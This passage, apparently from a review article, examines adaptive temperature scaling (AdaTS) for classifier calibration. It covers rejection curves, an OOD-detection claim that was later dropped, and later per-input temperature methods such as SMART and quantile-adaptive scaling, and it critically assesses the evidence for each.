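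$$\alpha\,\bar\Phi_i + (1-\alpha)\,\bar\Phi_j, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

Here $\bar\Phi_i$ is the average for class i. Joy and colleagues computed the temperature at each point on the line. Between "automobile" and "bird", it is low at both ends and rises significantly in the middle, where the features resemble neither class. Between "cat" and "dog", it stays high. They suggest that a mixture of cat and dog is a plausible image, unlike a mixture of car and bird.

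This shows that the temperature network has learned something sensible about the space between classes. But it is more a demonstration than a test, because they chose the pairs to make the plot clear, and because there may be no real photograph whose features lie halfway between those of a car and a bird.

### Rejecting uncertain predictions

One use of confidence is to decide which predictions to hand over to a person. An accuracy-rejection curve shows how well this works by plotting accuracy on the remaining predictions as the classifier rejects more predictions, starting with the least confident. *PredictaBoard* (2025) describes the curve as starting at the classifier's ordinary accuracy, when it rejects nothing, and ending at 100%. Joy and colleagues report the area under this curve, which they call AURRA. It equals the average accuracy over all rejection rates, so higher is better.

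AURRA depends only on how the predictions rank by confidence. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) recommends rejection curves for this reason. With a fixed confidence threshold, such as 0.9, two classifiers with different temperatures would reject different numbers of images, so comparing their accuracies would mean little.

Temperatures that vary between images can change the order in which a classifier rejects its predictions. In a two-class problem, a classifier might get one image wrong with a logit gap of 4 and another right with a gap of 3. Its confidences would be 0.98 and 0.95, so it would reject the correct prediction first. If AdaTS gives the first image a temperature of 4 and leaves the second at 1, the confidences become 0.73 and 0.95, and the classifier would reject the wrong prediction first.

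A single temperature can change the order of images by confidence when there are three or more classes, but not when there are two. For example, an image with logits of 4, 0 and 0 has a confidence of 0.96, and one with logits of 3, 0 and −5 has 0.95. At T = 2 the order reverses, with confidences of 0.79 and 0.81. The first image's confidence falls further because two competing classes gain probability as T rises. This is why the single temperature has a slightly different AURRA from the unscaled network in the results below, which are in percent.

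| Dataset | Network | Unscaled | Single T | AdaTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 93.07 | 92.97 | 93.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet50 | 93.96 | 93.62 | 94.03 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | WideResNet | 84.21 | 84.05 | 84.68 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet50 | 79.84 | 79.58 | 81.26 |

Joy and colleagues conclude that a single temperature improves calibration but worsens rejection, while AdaTS improves both, which they call "a significant advantage". The results go in the direction they claim, but most of the differences are tiny. On CIFAR-100, AdaTS improves on the unscaled ResNet50 by 0.07 points, with standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.18. When they also ranked predictions by entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over the classes, AdaTS did slightly worse than no scaling, at 93.84 against 93.87.

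AURRA matters more than its place in the paper suggests because, unlike ECE, it measures how well a method separates easy images from hard ones. In the earlier example, two equally large groups have the same confidence, but the classifier is right on 99% of one and 60% of the other. With a single temperature, it rejects images at random, and the AURRA is 79.5. With separate temperatures, it rejects the hard images first, and the AURRA rises to 93.0.

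Real classifiers have less room for improvement, since their confidence already separates right from wrong predictions fairly well. A classifier with accuracy $a$ reaches its maximum AURRA, $a(1 - \ln a)$, if it rejects all its mistakes before any correct prediction. For the cross-entropy ResNet50 on CIFAR-100, with 77.9% accuracy, the maximum is 97.4. Assuming the rejection results come from the same networks, AdaTS closed about 2% of the gap between the unscaled network and a perfect ranking. On Tiny-ImageNet, where ResNet50's accuracy is 55.3% and the maximum is about 88.0, it closed about 17%. So the temperatures seem to add some information about which predictions are wrong on Tiny-ImageNet, and almost none on CIFAR-100.

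Even the Tiny-ImageNet result needs some caution. The standard deviation of ResNet50's AURRA falls from 2.10 without scaling to 0.49 with AdaTS. But each curve begins at the network's accuracy, which varies by 2.19 points between runs and which AdaTS cannot change. Either AdaTS helped the worst networks far more than the best ones, or the two figures come from different sets of runs.

### The claim about unfamiliar inputs

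Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means identifying inputs that belong to none of the known classes. A common approach is to treat low confidence as a sign that an input is OOD. One could test this by showing a CIFAR-10 classifier both CIFAR-10 photographs and pictures of house numbers, and measuring how well its confidence separates the two.

The results on corrupted images don't measure how well the classifier recognizes unfamiliar inputs. A blurred cat is still a cat, so the classifier can be right or wrong about it, and we can compare its confidence with its accuracy. A house number belongs to none of the ten classes, so the test is whether the classifier is less confident about it than about an image that does belong to one.

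AdaTS could plausibly help if unfamiliar images had low densities under every class Gaussian. But the calibration set contains no such images, so the temperature network never learns to give them a high T.

The abstract that circulated with the first version of the preprint, in July 2022, included the statement "we observe improved results on OOD detection". It gave no figures or dataset names. Neither the second version of the preprint nor the main text of the AAAI paper contains a detection experiment, and there are no known figures supporting the claim. The abstracts for the ICML workshop and later for AAAI omit the statement.

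The omission doesn't prove that the result was wrong. The same sentence of the original abstract also included the claim that AdaTS measures how hard each image is, and that claim was removed too, although the AAAI paper still has the experiments on hardness. But later accounts by the people involved are consistent with a method for calibration alone. In the abstract of his Oxford thesis, *Variational autoencoders for supervision, calibration and multimodal learning*, Joy describes the work as a way to calibrate existing classifiers and does not mention detection.

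Dokania (2023) likewise presented AdaTS under calibration in *Calibration of Deep Neural Networks and Beyond…*, a tutorial at a computer vision conference in Paris. He then asked "What about out-of-distribution?" and turned to RegMixup, a different method he had developed with Pinto and others. RegMixup blends pairs of training images and trains the classifier to be less certain about the blends. Unlike AdaTS, it therefore gives the classifier examples of unfamiliar inputs during training.

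In *ATS*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and colleagues (2024) present a different method with a similar name, designed specifically to improve OOD detection. Their results are not evidence about AdaTS.

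## Other ways to set a temperature for each input, and later tests

AdaTS computes its temperatures from the classifier's features. Other methods use simpler signals, such as the logits or the confidence, and their success is relevant to whether AdaTS needs a VAE.

### Image regions, logits and entropy

Ding and co-authors worked on image segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. In *Local Temperature Scaling for Probability Calibration* (2021), they predicted a temperature for each location, so the edge of an object can have a different temperature from its interior.

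Tomani, Cremers and Buettner applied the idea to whole images in *Parameterized Temperature Scaling* (2022). Their small neural network computes a T for each prediction from its logits. It doesn't need access to the classifier's internal layers, but it gives the same T to any two images that have the same logits.

Balanya, Maroñas and Ramos (2022), in *Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Robust Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, compared simple and flexible methods of this kind. Neural networks did best with plenty of calibration data but tended to fail when data were scarce. They proposed computing T from the entropy of the prediction instead, which takes very few parameters. AdaTS fits two networks to the calibration set, so their warning about scarce data applies to it.

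### Hidden layers

A language model gives a confidence for every token (a word or part of a word). In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024), Xie and co-authors predict a temperature for each token from the model's hidden features. They report calibration improvements of 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three language benchmarks.

For OOD detection, Krumpl and co-authors calculate T from the activations of the classifier's intermediate layers, because the final features may have lost information that would reveal an unfamiliar image.

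Anirudh and Thiagarajan (2022) also address OOD detection, in *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring*, but they change how the classifier is trained. The classifier receives each image as a reference image plus the difference between the two, and the temperature depends on how much the predictions for that image vary when the reference changes. Good OOD detection doesn't show that the classifier's confidence matches its accuracy.

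### The gap between the two largest logits

In *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2026) set each input's temperature T using only the gap m between its two largest logits. (Haolan Guo is not the Guo of the 2017 paper on temperature scaling.) Their method, SMART, passes m through a network with 16 hidden units that returns a positive T. The network has 49 parameters regardless of the number of classes.

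They argue that the gap directly measures how hard an image is. On CIFAR-10 it correlates (r = 0.68) with the size of the smallest change to an image that alters the prediction. They also show that the gap limits which temperatures can produce a chosen confidence p. For K classes and p above one half,

$$\frac{m}{\ln\bigl((K-1)\,p/(1-p)\bigr)} \;\le\; T \;\le\; \frac{m}{\ln\bigl(p/(1-p)\bigr)}$$

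With two classes the limits are equal and give the same formula as in the earlier example of easy and hard images. They can be far apart when there are many classes. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a gap of 4 and a target confidence of 0.8, T can be anywhere between about 0.5 and 2.9. Both limits are proportional to the gap m, so the interval widens as the gap grows, although Haolan Guo and colleagues write that it narrows. The limits also don't determine the right confidence, which depends on how often the classifier is correct on such images.

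Even so, the results are strong. The table gives ECE in percent. The spline method of Gupta and co-authors fits a smooth curve that maps confidence to accuracy.

| Images | Network | Unscaled | Single T | Tomani | Splines | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Wide-ResNet | 3.24 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 1.74 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 17.53 | 5.61 | 1.96 | 3.48 | 1.37 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 3.65 | 2.17 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
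| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 5.62 | 3.60 | 1.23 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | ResNet-50 | 22.32 | 2.06 | 1.69 | 9.76 | 0.92 |

ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a newer design than the ResNets. Its ECE of 0.48% is close to the figure of about 0.4% that chance alone could produce on the 40,000 test images, assuming 24,000 of them have a confidence near 0.97 and the rest are spread evenly over the other 14 groups.

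The same paper's main results give this network an ECE of 0.48, but its comparison of training-loss settings reports a worse figure, 0.84, for the same settings. At 0.84, SMART would be barely ahead of splines.

Haolan Guo and colleagues most likely fitted the temperature for ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings, on drawings. A single T lowers ResNet-50's ECE on this dataset from 22.32 to 2.06. The same network's calibration error on photographs is less than four points, so a T fitted on photographs could hardly remove 20 points of error on drawings. The results are therefore probably not evidence that a temperature fitted on photographs works on drawings.

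For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the temperature T that SMART learns rises almost linearly with the gap, so the images with the clearest winner get the highest temperatures. For ViT-B/16, the curve is roughly U-shaped. Neither pattern fits the intuition behind AdaTS that harder images need a higher T. The two-class formula may explain why T rises. If accuracy levels off at 99%, keeping the confidence at 0.99 requires a T of 1.1 for a gap of 5 and 2.2 for a gap of 10. A high temperature therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an image is hard, which makes histograms of temperatures, such as those in the AdaTS paper, difficult to interpret.

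### Whether to train on NLL or on calibration error

SMART also differs from AdaTS in what it minimises. AdaTS trains its temperature network on NLL, while SMART uses a smooth version of ECE:

$$\sum_b \pi_b\left(\sqrt{(\hat p_b-\hat a_b)^2+\delta^2}-\delta\right)$$

Here $\pi_b$ is the share of predictions in group b, $\hat p_b$ their mean confidence and $\hat a_b$ their accuracy. Each prediction counts partly towards neighbouring groups, and the small constant δ rounds off the corner of the absolute value. Unlike ordinary ECE, the loss is smooth enough for gradient descent because of these changes.

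Haolan Guo and colleagues object to NLL because it can fall while ECE rises. When they trained SMART's network on NLL for another vision transformer, ViT-B/32, ECE began to rise after epoch 30. By epoch 80, NLL had fallen by 15% and ECE had risen by a relative 8%, which would take an ECE of 3.0% to about 3.2%.

The choice of training loss can have a much larger effect. On ViT-B/16, SMART's network has an ECE of 3.62 when trained on NLL, hardly better than a single temperature, and 0.48 when trained on the smooth ECE. The difference is far smaller on ResNet-50, where the ECE is 0.93 with NLL and 0.52 with the smooth ECE. Joy and colleagues tested AdaTS only on networks of the ResNet family, so the ViT-B/16 result may have little bearing on their experiments. Their comparison may even have put AdaTS at a disadvantage, since they chose the single temperature by its ECE but trained AdaTS on NLL.

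This is partly because NLL depends on the probabilities of all the classes, so the T that minimises it need not make confidence equal accuracy.

Haolan Guo and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a change in the temperatures lowers NLL while raising a lower bound on a smoothed calibration error. This doesn't prove that the error itself rises, but the experiments show that it can. Their guarantee for SMART's own loss is loose too. It limits the smoothed error to the loss plus a term that they estimate could be as large as 19 percentage points, while the errors in question are below one point.

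The main reply to their objection is that NLL rewards a classifier for telling right answers from wrong ones, and ECE doesn't, as in the example of easy and hard images. This matters more for temperatures that vary between images than for a single T, because a flexible network has more ways to reduce ECE by making confidences alike. Identical confidences don't help anyone decide which predictions to check.

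Haolan Guo and colleagues accept that NLL measures more than calibration and don't claim that SMART is best by every score. SMART lowers NLL for most of their CIFAR networks, but for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 with one form of focal loss, it raised NLL slightly, from 0.875 to 0.881, while reducing ECE from 5.16 to 0.56. They report no accuracy-rejection curves, which would show whether SMART helps identify mistakes.

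The Brier score is another possible loss, and it also rewards telling easy images from hard ones. Training SMART's network with it gives an ECE of 0.80 on ViT-B/16, close to the result for the smooth ECE. On ResNet-50 it gives 1.38, which is worse than the 0.93 from NLL. The problem on ViT-B/16 therefore seems to come from NLL in particular, and the best loss depends on the network.

### The rank of the confidence

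Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, use only the confidence. They find the share q of calibration examples whose confidence is no higher than that of the new image, and set

$$T = a(1-q) + b$$

They fit two positive numbers, a and b, by minimising NLL. With a = 1 and b = 0.8, for example, an image at the 95th percentile of confidence gets a T of 0.85, and one at the 5th percentile gets 1.75. The method can raise high confidences and lower low ones, but it always gives the least confident images the highest temperatures. SMART learned the opposite pattern for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, at least when images are ordered by gap.

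The table shows their ECE results for ViT-B/16. Isotonic regression also uses only the confidence, fitting a rising step function from confidence to accuracy.

| Test images | Unscaled | Single T | Isotonic regression | Quantile-adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5.77 | 3.28 | 2.80 | 2.49 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.79 | 9.43 | 4.67 | 2.26 |
| CIFAR-100-C, strongest corruption | 32.96 | 29.27 | 20.55 | 9.89 |

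The single temperature is a weak baseline on CIFAR-100. Its error of 9.43 after fitting suggests that a different T would have done considerably better, so the method's lead there may be exaggerated. Chakraborty and colleagues also didn't compare the method with SMART, splines or Tomani and co-authors' method.

The improvement on corrupted images is more interesting, because they fitted a and b on clean ones. The method ranks each new image against a fixed list of calibration confidences, so q depends only on the image's confidence. If blur lowers the confidence of every image, every q falls and every T rises. This explanation relies on the ranks changing, and it is simpler than theirs, which attributes the improvement to ranks that they expect to stay stable when corruption changes the scale of all confidences.

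More flexible versions of the formula did slightly better on clean CIFAR-100 and worse on corrupted images. Replacing the straight line with ten segments lowered ECE from 2.26 to 2.25 on clean images but raised it from 9.89 to 10.64 on corrupted ones. This agrees with Balanya and co-authors' warning about flexible methods.

The results of Chakraborty and colleagues include a column headed "AdaTS", with an ECE of 3.01 for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, but it can't count as evidence about the method of Joy and colleagues because it's unclear which method produced the figures. Chakraborty and colleagues cite Hekler, Brinker and Buettner for it and describe the method as averaging the logits of several altered copies of each image, which AdaTS doesn't do. The papers by Joy and colleagues and by Hekler and colleagues both appeared in the AAAI proceedings of 2023, which may have caused the mix-up.

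### What this implies about the VAE

Methods that use only the confidence achieve most of the available reduction in ECE. When Haolan Guo and colleagues gave SMART's network the confidence instead of the gap, its ECE on ImageNet was 0.75 for ViT-B/16 and 0.97 for ResNet-50, compared with 3.60 and 2.17 for a single temperature. Giving the network all 1,000 logits, which contain far more information, was no better overall (0.97 and 0.87).

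This shouldn't be surprising, since a curve that accurately maps confidence to accuracy is enough to bring ECE close to zero without a VAE.

The VAE is justified only if it does something such a curve can't. A curve that keeps the confidences in order leaves AURRA unchanged, so AdaTS's 1.4-point gain in AURRA for ResNet50 on Tiny-ImageNet is better evidence that the features add information. That gain supports using the features, but not necessarily a VAE.

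### When annotators disagree

Most datasets record one label per image, even if people disagree about what the image shows. Suppose seven people in ten call a blurred picture a cat and three call it a dog. The dataset records "cat", and minimizing NLL then pushes the confidence in that label towards 1, although only 70% of people chose it.

Tao, Luo and colleagues, who all also worked on SMART, tested whether temperatures for each input solve this problem in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026). They measured ECE against labels drawn at random from those that different annotators gave. Their adaptive method had a higher ECE than a single temperature in all eight combinations of dataset and network, though the difference was below one point in seven of them. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 photographs with about 51 labels each, ECE was 4.40 with the adaptive method and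 4.29 with a single temperature. The largest difference, 13.09 against 11.63, was for a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Four of the eight combinations used simulated annotators.

Tao and colleagues cite Joy and colleagues for the adaptive method, but they ran a much simpler one. It computes T from a weighted sum of the largest logit, the entropy, the confidence and the gap between the two highest probabilities. It has no VAE and doesn't use the classifier's features, so the results don't show how AdaTS would perform.

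They conclude that extra flexibility brings no benefit when the training labels are unsuitable for the purpose. But when they measured NLL against all the annotators' labels, the adaptive method lowered it in five of the eight cases, left it unchanged in one and raised it in two. So whether the extra flexibility helps depends partly on the metric, as it does for SMART.

Better labels made a far larger difference. When Tao and colleagues fitted a single temperature to the annotators' full range of labels, the ResNet-50's ECE fell from 4.29 to 1.51. Using one randomly chosen annotation per image worked about as well. AdaTS also learns from one agreed label per image, so its training labels don't directly record where people disagree.

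### Energy and tests on shifted data

Kim and Kwon (2024), in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, use a quantity called the free energy:

$$F(x) = -\ln \sum_j e^{s_j}$$

Kim and Kwon start from an ordinary single temperature and adjust it for each image, depending on how typical its energy is of correct and of incorrect predictions. Unlike the confidence, the energy depends on the overall level of the logits. Adding 10 to every logit, for example, lowers the energy by 10 but leaves the probabilities unchanged. Besides calibration examples, their method uses some images unrelated to the task.

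Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested whether this extra data explains its success. They trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic changes in the data, such as X-rays from different scanners and wildlife photographs from new locations. They also gave the unrelated images (photographs of textures) to simpler methods, including single-temperature scaling.

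For single models, adding a small number of these images to the calibration set was the most effective way to improve calibration on shifted data, regardless of the correction method. Newer methods designed for such shifts did not necessarily do much better than simpler ones. Improving calibration on shifted data often made it worse on ordinary data. The large errors AdaTS leaves on corrupted images may therefore be due as much to its calibration set, which contains only clean images, as to how it computes T.

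Roschewitz and colleagues did not test AdaTS. Haolan Guo and colleagues cite it but don't run it, Tao and colleagues ran a simpler substitute, and the origin of the "AdaTS" figures reported by Chakraborty and colleagues is uncertain. None of these four studies is an independent test of AdaTS.
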